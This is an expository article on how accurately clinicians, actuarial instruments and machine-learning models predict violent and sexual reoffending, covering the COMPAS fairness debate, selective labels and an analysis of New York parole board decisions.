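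Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham (2013) could make a better comparison in Oregon, because some juries there had predicted violence and others had not. They examined the disciplinary records of 115 men convicted of aggravated murder, covering an average of about 15 years. About one man in ten was violent whichever way the jury had decided, so 90% of the predictions of violence were wrong and the predictions carried no information. Tighter control of the men sentenced to death may have hidden some difference between the groups. The study also tested jurors' predictions, and jurors had heard much besides expert testimony, so it is only indirect evidence about psychiatrists.

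American lawyers still argue about what experts may tell a court. Slobogin (2025), in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, argues that opinions about dangerousness should have to meet the rules for scientific evidence. Experts would have to show that their method is accurate and that it adds to what the judge or jury could work out unaided. Grigson's testimony, given with certainty about a man he had never met, would surely fail this test. More recent experts have given capital juries scores from the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, a rating scale for psychopathy. However, Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* reports serious concerns about whether those scores are reliable and accurate enough for this purpose.

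### Evidence of modest skill

Mossman tested whether the clinicians in the older studies had ranked people better than chance. Four of the studies in Monahan's book had enough data, the three in the table and Steadman's. Their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Each study recorded only yes-or-no judgements, so Mossman had to assume the shape of the curve linking them to other possible cutoffs. The results also vary a lot between studies, and two of the four come from Patuxent. The average shows that some clinicians had some skill, but it is a poor guide to how well any particular clinician can predict.

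The best-known direct test is *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, by Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993). Clinicians in the psychiatric emergency department of a large city hospital rated how concerned they were that each patient would be violent over the next six months. The researchers matched each of 357 patients who had caused concern with one who had not, pairing patients of the same sex, race and admission status and of similar age. They interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and searched official records. During the six months, 53% of the patients who had caused concern were violent, compared with 36% of the others.

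The clinicians clearly had some ability to predict violence. The matching makes the result more impressive, because it removed any advantage from knowing that young people are more violent than old ones. Their 17-point advantage came from whatever else they had noticed, but it was small. Within this sample, the figures imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 58%, so a clinician's concern multiplied the odds of violence by only 1.4, compared with 3 for the imagined assessor in the worked example. More than a third of the patients who caused no concern were also violent.

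The clinicians predicted violence better than chance for men, whether or not the patient had a history of violence, but no better than chance for women. Slightly under half of the women in the study were violent, a somewhat higher rate than among the men, yet the clinicians had predicted violence about half as often for women as for men.

These predictions look better than the older ones partly because the researchers searched harder for violence. Heilbrun and Witte list poor measurement of violence among the faults of the early research, along with weak predictor variables and narrow samples. Researchers designed the MacArthur study to correct such faults. They recruited patients aged 18 to 40 from acute wards in three cities and tried to interview each one every ten weeks for a year after discharge. They also interviewed someone who knew the patient well, and checked arrest and hospital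 records. They counted an act as violent if it injured someone, was a sexual assault, or involved a weapon, including a threat made with the weapon in hand. The interviews and records together identified about six times as many violent patients as official records alone.

If records had missed the same proportion of the violence in the emergency-department study, the 53% would have shrunk to about 9%, and the same predictions would have appeared wrong nine times in ten. But missing data can't explain the New York result unless the records missed more violence by the people judged dangerous than by those judged safe.

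The MacArthur researchers also compared patients in Pittsburgh with other residents of the same neighbourhoods. Patients with no symptoms of alcohol or drug abuse were no more violent than neighbours without such symptoms. Substance abuse raised the rate of violence in both groups, and it was more common among the patients. A clinician who predicts violence from mental illness alone is therefore relying on weak evidence.

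### Short-term and long-term predictions

Otto reviewed the studies published after Monahan's book and concluded that at least one in two short-term predictions was correct, compared with one in three long-term ones. Short-term predictions should be more accurate, because a clinician in an emergency room sees the patient in the state that may cause the violence and often knows whom the patient is angry with. To predict the coming week, the clinician has to assume only that this state will last a few more days.

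Whether a five-year forecast proves correct also depends on what happens after it is made. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* describes a study of 327 men released from Massachusetts prisons in 1959. Of those who held a job for at least a month during their first three months out, 65% completed their parole successfully, compared with 36% of the others. Steadier men may have been more likely both to keep a job and to complete parole. But if work itself helped, an assessor who saw a man before his release could not have known whether he would find any.

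Long confinement also makes dangerousness harder to predict, because the clinician has seen the person only in custody. Schwitzgebel, writing about the law on dangerousness in the 1970s, noted that some dangerous behaviour occurs only in particular social settings, so good conduct on a ward may prove little. He described an Illinois case in which four psychiatrists could not tell whether a sexual offender had recovered after six years in custody. The appeal court asked the trial court to consider moving him to a halfway house, where others could observe his behaviour. Schwitzgebel preferred short, closely supervised releases of this kind to long confinement based on an uncertain forecast.

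Despite these arguments, Mossman found little evidence that clinicians rank people more accurately over short periods. The average AUC was 0.69 for predictions covering three to seven days, 0.72 for one to six months, and 0.67 for three to five years, with overlapping margins of error. Short-term predictions may seem better mainly because the patients are in acute crisis. Violence is common among such patients, so a prediction of violence is more often right even if the clinician is no more skilled. A longer follow-up favours long-term predictions, because each person has more time to be violent and there are fewer false positives. Comparing a one-week forecast in an emergency ward with a five-year forecast in a prison hospital mixes both effects.

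### Why clinicians make mistakes

Neglecting the base rate is a common error, and the clinicians in the emergency-department study seem to have made it. They seem to have assumed that women patients, like women in general, are much less violent than men, which was untrue of the women they assessed. Clinicians can also set their estimates too high. McNiel and Binder (1991) asked nurses to estimate the chance that newly admitted patients would attack someone during their first week on the ward. Of the patients the nurses gave at least a two-in-three chance, 40% attacked someone, compared with 10% of those they gave a chance of one in three or less. The nurses ranked the patients fairly well but greatly overstated the danger from the highest group.

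Giving assessors the statistics does not necessarily help. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* describes experiments in which people judged offenders after seeing each offender's statistical chance of success on parole. They predicted worse outcomes for an offender with a 35% chance than for one with a 55% chance, but treated 55% and 75% alike, so they used the statistic only when it was unfavourable. Describing the risk in words such as "good" or "poor" reduced the problem.

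Clinicians also gave too much weight to the original offence. Cocozza and Steadman (1978) found that the New York psychiatrists had decided which defendants were dangerous largely by the seriousness of the current charge. The court already knew the charge, so the psychiatrists told it little that was new. The defendants they called dangerous proved no more violent than the rest.

More information can make predictions less accurate. Bartlett and Green (1966) asked psychologists to predict students' grades, once from four facts and once from the same four plus 18 others. With all 22 facts, the psychologists were less accurate but more confident. Predicting grades is very different from predicting violence, but a thick psychiatric file may well have the same effect on an assessor.

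Clinicians would normally correct some of these habits with practice, but they seldom learn that someone they detained was harmless. Monahan put this lack of feedback first among his explanations for overprediction. In the first of the Toronto studies, the psychiatrists did not know that anyone would check their predictions against what happened. Webster and his colleagues thought this might have made the test unfair, but most psychiatrists routinely made such predictions without expecting anyone to check them.

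## Statistical instruments tested on released people

The designers of an actuarial instrument first find out what a group of released people did, which psychiatrists seldom learned, and then write a rule for scoring the next person. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares the method to insurance, because all that matters is how strongly a fact is associated with the outcome, so the designers don't need to explain why young men are more violent than old ones.

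### How researchers build an instrument

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built the best-known early instrument in 1928. He studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions and chose 21 facts that separated those who had violated parole from those who had not, including type of offence, work record and marital status. A man got one point for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average violation rate. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer.

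These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Burgess calculated them from the same men he had used to choose the facts. If you search through enough facts about any group, some will match the outcome by chance, and those matches won't hold in the next group. Statisticians call this overfitting. To guard against it, researchers test the instrument on people whose data weren't used to build it, a step called external validation.

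Burgess gave every fact the same weight, but the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), one of the first modern actuarial instruments, gives different facts different weights. The weights come from a study of men whom a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario had treated or assessed, 31% of whom were violent again after release. Each characteristic adds or subtracts one point for every five percentage points by which the rate of violence among men who had it differed from 31%. If 41% of the men with a characteristic were violent again, it adds two points. The assessor adds up the scores on 12 items, and the total puts the offender in one of nine risk categories. The 2013 revision, VRAG-R, used a larger sample, added an item on sexual offending, and kept only the part of the Psychopathy Checklist that covers antisocial conduct.

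Structured professional judgement fixes the list of risk factors but leaves the final rating to the assessor. The best-known instrument of this kind, the HCR-20, lists ten factors from the person's history, five about their present state and five about the circumstances they will face. The assessor considers all 20 and then rates the risk as low, moderate or high. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* warns against reading such a category as a probability. The same article classes COMPAS, which some American courts use, as an actuarial instrument. COMPAS combines a questionnaire with the defendant's criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 10, and the company that sells it keeps the exact formula secret.

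Static-99R, an actuarial instrument for men convicted of sexual offences, is short enough to score by hand. An assessor might, for example, score a 42-year-old man who is about to leave prison after sexually assaulting a woman he had never met. He has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence and one for assault, and courts have sentenced him twice before. He has never lived with a partner for two years.

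| Item | Rule | His points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | Under 35: 1; 35–39: 0; 40–59: −1; 60 or over: −3 | −1 |
| Lived with a partner for at least two years | No: 1 | 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current offence | Yes: 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | Yes: 1 | 1 |
| Earlier sexual offences | 0 to 3, depending on the number of charges and convictions | 1 |
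| Earlier sentencing occasions | Four or more: 1 | 0 |
| Conviction for a sexual offence without contact | Yes: 1 | 0 |
| Any victim outside the family | Yes: 1 | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | Yes: 1 | 1 |
| Any male victim | Yes: 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | Possible range −3 to 12 | **4** |

A score of 4 puts him in the "above average" category. In the designers' published norms for ordinary prison and probation samples, about 11% of men with this score were charged with or convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. If he were 33 with the same record, he would score 6, which corresponds to about 20%. At 61 he would score 2, which corresponds to about 6%.

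The original Static-99, which the California evaluators used, gave much less weight to age. It added a point for men under 25 and treated all older men alike, so a man of 50 scored the same as a man of 26 with the same record. That may explain part of the gap between the 36% it predicted for the men Padilla studied and the 6.5% he found. The designers changed the age item after discovering that it overstated the risk of older men.

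### How accurate the instruments are

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined tests of nine common instruments on 73 groups from 13 countries. The groups contained about 24,800 people, nearly a quarter of whom offended over an average of four years. They counted everyone rated at moderate or high risk as flagged. For instruments designed to predict violence, the median share of flagged people who were later violent was 41%, and the median share of unflagged people who were not was 91%. For instruments designed to predict sexual offending, the share of flagged people who committed another sexual offence was only 23%, largely because such offences were less common.

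The violence instruments had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 36%, and the median base rate was 32%. At those rates, 320 people in a group of 1,000 would be violent, and an instrument would flag 294 of them. It would also flag 435 of the 680 who would not be violent, or 60% of the 729 people flagged. It would clear the other 271 people, of whom 26 would be violent.

Fazel and his colleagues concluded that the instruments are better at screening out low-risk people than at identifying dangerous ones. They calculated that a hospital could typically discharge ten people rated low risk before one of them was violent. This is useful because people rated low risk are violent at less than a third of the group's overall rate. But in the example, only about a quarter of the group is rated low risk, and nearly two-thirds of the harmless people are rated higher risk.

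The median AUC of these violence instruments was 0.72, meaning that in a pair of one violent and one harmless person, the typical instrument scored the violent person higher about 72% of the time. But real groups usually contain many more harmless people than violent ones, so even if only a small fraction of the harmless people score high, they can outnumber the violent people with high scores.

A stricter cutoff helps less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of violent and non-violent people both follow bell curves with the same spread. An AUC of 0.72 then puts the two averages only about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily. A cutoff strict enough to flag only 30% of the violent people would still flag about 9% of the others. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, it would flag 30 violent people and about 80 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of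 those flagged would be harmless. It would also clear the other 70 violent people.

Some instruments that predict heart disease have similar AUCs, as Fazel and his colleagues note, but a false alarm about heart disease may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary pill.

Later reviews found similar accuracy. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. It pooled only independent tests on more than 100 people. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20, and 0.64 for Static-99, which was designed for sexual reoffending. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 reached 0.72 on their own, so the other ten items added no measurable accuracy. According to *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric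 patients in China*, a first assessment with the full HCR-20 usually takes 15 hours of staff time.

The VRAG-R performs about as well as the instrument it replaced. Across 15 studies with 3,932 participants in seven countries, its pooled AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending, counting sexual offences as violent, and 0.65 for sexual reoffending alone. It did not predict violence inside institutions in the two studies that tested this.

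Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and her colleagues reviewed checked calibration, which an AUC does not measure. That study tested FoVOx, a 12-item instrument that one of the reviewers, Seena Fazel, helped develop. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, often because the studies did not report calibration. They acknowledged that their checklist, designed for general medicine, may be too strict for research on crime.

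The same review raises a problem that affects nearly all these tests. Hospitals and probation officers watch high-scoring people more closely, treat them more intensively and sometimes lock them up again. If a high scorer then does nothing violent, a researcher can't tell whether the score was wrong or these measures worked. Some apparent false positives may therefore be people who would otherwise have been violent, although Fazel and his colleagues looked for signs of this in the earlier studies and found none.

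Machine learning has not clearly improved on these results. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to September 2025 and found 40 models, most built with methods such as random forests and neural networks. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.98. Most were between 0.70 and 0.80, and five exceeded 0.90.

The highest figures deserve little trust until another study replicates them. Only three of the 38 studies tested a model on people from another place or period. Flexible models also need many examples. The reviewers applied a guideline of at least 20 violent outcomes for each fact a model considers, and half the models had fewer than ten. Overfitting tends to produce impressive results like these on a model's own data, and the reviewers judged current models to have poor clinical utility.

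Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes an analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel, who found that studies by an instrument's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest. Ryland (2025) found an overall AUC of 0.67 for instruments that police officers use, across 29 studies of more than 256,000 people, and the developers' own studies again reported better results than independent ones. This bias need not mean dishonesty, since designers may apply their instruments more carefully than a busy hospital does. Either way, independent studies are a better guide to the accuracy a parole board would get.

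### Instruments compared with clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a fixed rule. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better. According to Palo Alto University, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found statistical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) combined 67 and put the advantage at 13% overall and 17% for predictions of violence or crime.

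Sonja Starr, a legal scholar, argued in 2014 that this research did not show that instruments predict crime better than judges do. She said that the average advantage was modest and that most of the studies came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found that the evidence about offenders was also weak. They found nine systematic reviews that favoured structured methods, but none had directly compared risk instruments with clinical judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier. Many had treated an official's decision to release someone as a prediction that the person was safe, as Monahan had done with clinicians' advice.

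Viljoen's group then carried out the missing comparison, which is the best evidence that the instruments' advantage is real. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) combined 31 studies that tested instruments and unaided judgements directly against each other, covering 45,673 judgements. The instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the result held after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

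In an earlier synthesis of 118 studies of sexual offenders (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009), reoffenders scored an average of 0.67 standard deviations above other offenders on actuarial instruments designed for sexual reoffending, compared with 0.42 for clinical judgement. These figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.62. In every 100 pairs of one reoffender and one other man, the instrument would rank about six more correctly than the clinician. Over thousands of decisions that difference affects many people, but both methods still make a great many errors.

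*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* makes the related criticism that it is too simple to say modern instruments are more accurate than clinicians. Courts and researchers lost faith in clinicians because about two in three of their predictions of violence were wrong. The figures from Fazel and his colleagues support this criticism, because if 41% of flagged people are violent, 59% are not, which improves on the clinicians' record by only a few people in every hundred. The two figures come from groups with different base rates, however, so they can't show how much of that improvement is due to the instruments.

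Untrained people can sometimes match an instrument too. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave volunteers from an online marketplace short descriptions of real defendants, and the volunteers' predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was also about as accurate. But Lin and colleagues (2020), in a reply described by Viljoen and her colleagues, noted that the volunteers had learned after every prediction whether it was right. When Lin's team withheld that feedback, the instruments were significantly more accurate than people. The second experiment is closer to clinicians' usual situation, but it doesn't challenge the result for the two-fact formula. That result, along with the HCR-20's ten historical items, suggests that a few simple facts provide most of the predictive accuracy.

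Fazel and his colleagues found that actuarial instruments and structured professional judgement predicted about equally well. For sexual offending, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that structured judgement did less well than actuarial instruments, though it may be more useful for planning treatment and supervision. They also found that accuracy tends to fall when clinicians adjust an actuarial score to reflect their own opinion, a finding that *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* highlights.

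Better predictions help only if officials use them. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* reports that adopting an instrument may reduce incarceration without making the public less safe, but much of the research is poor and its findings conflict. Researchers have not shown convincingly that using an instrument reduces violence.

### How well instruments work in new populations

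An instrument can fail in a new population by ranking people less accurately, or by ranking them just as well but assigning the wrong probabilities to their scores.

Instruments usually rank people somewhat less accurately outside the group they were built on. VRAG had an AUC of about 0.76 in its original group and 0.69 in the independent tests that Ogonah and her colleagues pooled, a loss of roughly a quarter of its advantage over chance. The drop can be larger in groups unlike the original one. In one study of young offenders, VRAG-R had an AUC of only 0.63 for violent reoffending, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the level of chance. *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China* reports that the HCR-20 and the Psychopathy Checklist have poor to moderate validity in Chinese settings.

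For many groups, there is too little evidence to tell how well the instruments predict reoffending. Only two of the 50 studies in Ogonah's review followed women alone, each with fewer than 100 participants, and none came from a low- or middle-income country. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability* reports that studies of sexual offenders with low intellectual ability typically include fewer than 20 people who reoffend. It pooled such studies and found that the instruments still had predictive value, but with numbers that small, chance could have considerably affected the results.

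The probabilities are more fragile than the ranking because they depend on the base rate. Suppose researchers build an instrument in a group where 30% of people are violent, and 40% of those with a certain score are violent. A hospital then uses it on patients of whom 10% are violent. Even if the score separates violent from nonviolent people exactly as well as before, only about 15% of patients with that score would be violent, by Bayes's theorem. A board that relied on the original 40% would overestimate these patients' risk nearly threefold.

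Static-99R's designers likewise found that the same score went with quite different reoffending rates in different samples, although higher scorers reoffended more often in nearly all of them. They eventually published separate norms for ordinary samples and for groups selected as high-risk, with considerably higher rates for the high-risk groups. An expert at a commitment hearing must therefore decide which group the man belongs to before reading off his risk, and that decision brings back some of the personal judgement that the scoring rule had removed.

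One remedy is to build instruments from large national records and test both ranking and calibration before anyone uses them. *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* describes OxRIS, a set of instruments built this way and tested on a separate sample. The OxRIS tools give probabilities instead of fixed categories, so each service can choose its own cutoff. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, advise anyone choosing a tool to ask how its designers derived it and who has validated it elsewhere. They count more than 200 instruments in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry, where rules typically require staff to use one.

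### Whether group rates apply to an individual

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group. If 36% of the people with a certain score reoffend, a judge may ask what that rate means for the individual defendant.

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued that an individual's risk estimate is virtually meaningless because its margin of error is so wide. They began with the usual margin of error for a group. If 36 of 100 men reoffended, the true rate for men like them probably lies between about 27% and 46%. They then applied the same formula to a single person by setting the sample size to one. With the rate still at 36%, the range widened to between about 3% and 91%.

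Several statisticians and the designers of VRAG replied that this was a misuse of the formula. A margin of error measures our uncertainty about a rate estimated from a sample of a given size, and the researchers had observed 100 men, not one. Hanson and Howard (2010) added that since an individual either reoffends or doesn't, an interval for his outcome will be extremely wide however good the instrument is. It would be just as wide if we knew for certain that his chance was 36%. A court therefore can't use the width to judge whether an instrument is accurate.

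The critics also pointed out that people rely on group rates for single decisions all the time. Meehl had used the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one loaded chamber or one with five. The odds matter to his choice even though he will pull the trigger only once.

The critics are right about the formula, but a version of the worry remains. People with the same score differ in ways the instrument ignores, whereas a revolver's chambers differ only in whether they hold a bullet. A man with a high score who has since become paralysed is plainly less dangerous than others with that score, and an assessor who knows this should use it. Palo Alto University likewise warns that a 40% rate in the original sample may not apply to a particular person, because his treatment, supervision and local conditions may differ. But clinicians who adjust scores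 tend to make them less accurate, so they evidently see more exceptions than there are.

Fazel and his colleagues hold that instruments can roughly sort people into groups but cannot safely settle one person's prognosis. That is hard to dispute when the instruments have a positive predictive value of 41%, meaning they are right about 41% of the people they flag. But the obstacle is this uncertainty rather than the use of group rates. An instrument that was right about 99% of the people it flagged would also rest on group rates, and few judges would refuse to apply it to an individual.

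### COMPAS and the fairness proofs

The dispute about COMPAS began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

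| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A flag was correct about equally often for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret a high score differently according to race. COMPAS does not use race as an input.

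Both sides had calculated correctly, and Chouldechova (2017) showed why they could disagree. Let *p* be the base rate in a group, *PPV* the positive predictive value and *S* the sensitivity. Among *N* people, the instrument correctly flags *S* × *p* × *N*. For each of these there are (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* people whom it flags wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of harmless people, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false positive rate:

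*False positive rate* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* × *S*

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, even if the scoring is unbiased. Take two groups of 1,000, and let both the positive predictive value and the sensitivity be 60%. With a base rate of 50%, the instrument correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 40%. With a base rate of 40%, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 27%.

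Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score for non-reoffenders is too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the instrument predicts perfectly. The result applies to any method that assigns probabilities, so it also covers probabilities that clinicians and parole boards assign without an algorithm.

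A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants. A flag would then indicate a higher risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, and two people with the same estimated risk could be treated differently because of race. The proofs don't establish which kind of equality matters more, so officials have to choose. A harmless person who fears wrongful detention will care most about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a score needs it to be calibrated.

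The base rates are open to challenge. ProPublica counted new charges, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. An instrument could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the danger Black defendants pose. Barenstein (2019) also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error lowers the positive predictive values but barely changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

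## Estimating what people refused release would have done

Suppose a parole board considers 100 prisoners and releases the 20 it trusts most. Two of them commit a violent offence, so the board was right about 18 of the 20 and may believe that it chooses well. But its records don't show what the other 80 would have done, so they would look the same whether its members are good judges of people or chose at random. If they are good judges, perhaps 40 of the 80 would have been violent. If they chose at random, about eight would have been, and the board is holding 72 people who would not have been violent.

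Researchers call this gap selective labels, because a person's record carries the label "offended" or "did not offend" only if an official selected that person for release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for testing an AI system in a field where people have made all the decisions so far. The only data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

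A statistical model alone can't establish what people refused release would have done. Suppose two prisoners have the same age and criminal record, but one talks calmly about his plans while the other threatens a board member, and the board releases only the first. A model trained on released prisoners, using only age and record, will give both men the same low risk estimate, likely underestimating the second man's risk. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, point out that a model can also overestimate risk if a board refuses people for an unrecorded reason associated with lower risk.

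When a court orders everyone freed, as in the Baxstrom case, researchers can see what the people who had been refused release go on to do, but such orders are rare. Researchers usually have to look for people whom one official refused and another released, or people who were refused by a board but later had to be freed by law.

### Strict and lenient judges

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. In a big city, many judges handle cases from the same pool, and some release far more defendants than others. The lenient judges' records therefore show what happened to the kind of defendant a stricter judge would have jailed.

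Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency between judges to study bail in New York City. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. If cases reach the judges more or less at random, the two sets of defendants are alike. The researchers can use a model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The lenient judge really did release the other 80, so the researchers know how each of them behaved. If fewer of these 80 offended than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

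In one simulation, jailing people by predicted risk instead of by bail judges' decisions would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but the researchers also found reductions in violent crime.

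In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About one judge in ten did at least as well, so a judge's private impressions sometimes have value.

The method can estimate outcomes only for people the most lenient official would release. This is a bigger limit for parole than for bail, because bail judges release most defendants, while parole boards often refuse most prisoners. Laqueur and Copus note that if the most lenient board member releases 40% of the prisoners he sees, his record can't be used to estimate what the other 60% would have done. They also had no data on which members had heard each case, so they needed another approach.

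### New York's parole board

Many New York prisoners serve sentences with a minimum and a maximum, such as 15 years to life. As the minimum approaches, a panel of two or three board members interviews the prisoner. If they refuse him release, he may wait up to two years for another hearing. Since 2011, state law has required the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Members also see a COMPAS risk score. Critics say the board still refuses low-risk people because of their original crime.

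Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 people had hearings, and the board granted parole in just under 20% of cases. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on the 4,168 men the board released. The model used 91 facts, including age, sentence, race and arrest history, to predict whether police would arrest a man within three years, either for any offence or for a violent felony. To guard against overfitting, they predicted each man's risk with a version of the model built without him. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for violent felony arrests, which is as good as most purpose-built instruments.

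They then applied the model to the men the board had refused. Their predicted risks were much like those of the men it had released. Either the board paid little attention to risk, or its members knew important things that were not among the 91 facts.

Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of such hidden knowledge in the repeat hearings of 3,642 men. They built another model to predict the board's decisions, and it put these men's average chance of release at 20% for the hearing where the board refused them. If board members had seen something damning that was missing from the data, fewer than 20% of the men should have been released at the next hearing. The board released 24%. The men might have improved in the meantime, but those with the best predicted chances at the earlier hearing were also the most likely to be released at the later one, which would be unlikely if the predictions had been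 badly wrong. However, this check tests only the predictions of release, not those of crime.

A more direct check used 6,784 men whom the board had refused to release but who left prison when their sentences ran out, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well, but it predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were, which is 30% more than predicted.

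That 11.7% is also one of the few direct measurements of what refused prisoners do. The rate was 6.9% among the men the board released, so the board did refuse a more dangerous group. The records explain part of the difference, since the model predicted 9% for the refused men. The rest may reflect things that board members noticed and the records omitted. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the refused men had no arrest for a violent felony. At that rate, the state would have to hold eight or nine such men for three years to prevent one such arrest.

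The remaining check used a change in the board's membership. After bad publicity in 2016 the governor appointed six new members, and in 2017 the release rate rose to 31%, although the records of prisoners coming up for parole looked much the same. Many of the 1,998 men released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the old board. Police arrested 17.6% of the 1,998 within a year, while the model had predicted 15%. The rate of violent arrests matched the predicted 3%. If the whole error came from the extra men the new board released, those men were about 50% more likely to be arrested than the model predicted.

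The model therefore underestimates the risk of refused men, by 30% to 50% on some measures. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that every refused man was twice as risky as the model predicted.

| | Actual, 2015 | If the predictions are right | If refused men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest within three years, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
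| Violent felony arrest within three years, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of prisoners released, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even on the pessimistic assumption, the board could have halved the rate of violent arrests by releasing the same number of men but choosing them by risk. Or it could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate. The researchers found that it could have done this while eliminating racial disparities in release.

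In the bottom row, the arrest rate stays the same but the number of arrests rises, because the board releases more men. If it releases 20 men in 100 and police arrest a third of them, that is about seven arrests, while releasing 49 at the same arrest rate leads to about 16. Many of the refused men would get out eventually, so some of those arrests would come sooner rather than be additional, but the public would still face more crime in the short run. The top two rows don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the board chose badly if its aim was to prevent crime.

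Laqueur and Copus also estimated what would have happened if the board had released everyone between 2012 and 2015. The violent arrest rate would have been 8%, compared with 6.9% among the men it did release. If the refused men were 30% riskier than predicted, as the men who served out their sentences were, the rate would have been about 10%. Refusing four prisoners in five therefore reduced the violent arrest rate among released men by one to three percentage points.

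The board may lawfully refuse release for reasons other than preventing crime. New York law also forbids a release that would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law", and members must consider statements from victims. If a member refuses to release a murderer who poses no danger because 15 years seems too short a punishment, that is not a bad prediction. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the board was poor at judging risk or cared about other things. They argue that the comparison is still useful because almost everyone agrees that risk should count for something. They also argue that the comparison assesses the law as well as the board.

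Only about 1% of released men who had been convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus take this as a sign that the board was punishing the worst crimes or protecting itself from scandal. However, men convicted of murder made up 18% of the board's releases and only 13% of its refusals, so the board released them slightly more often than other men, though far less often than their low risk would have justified.

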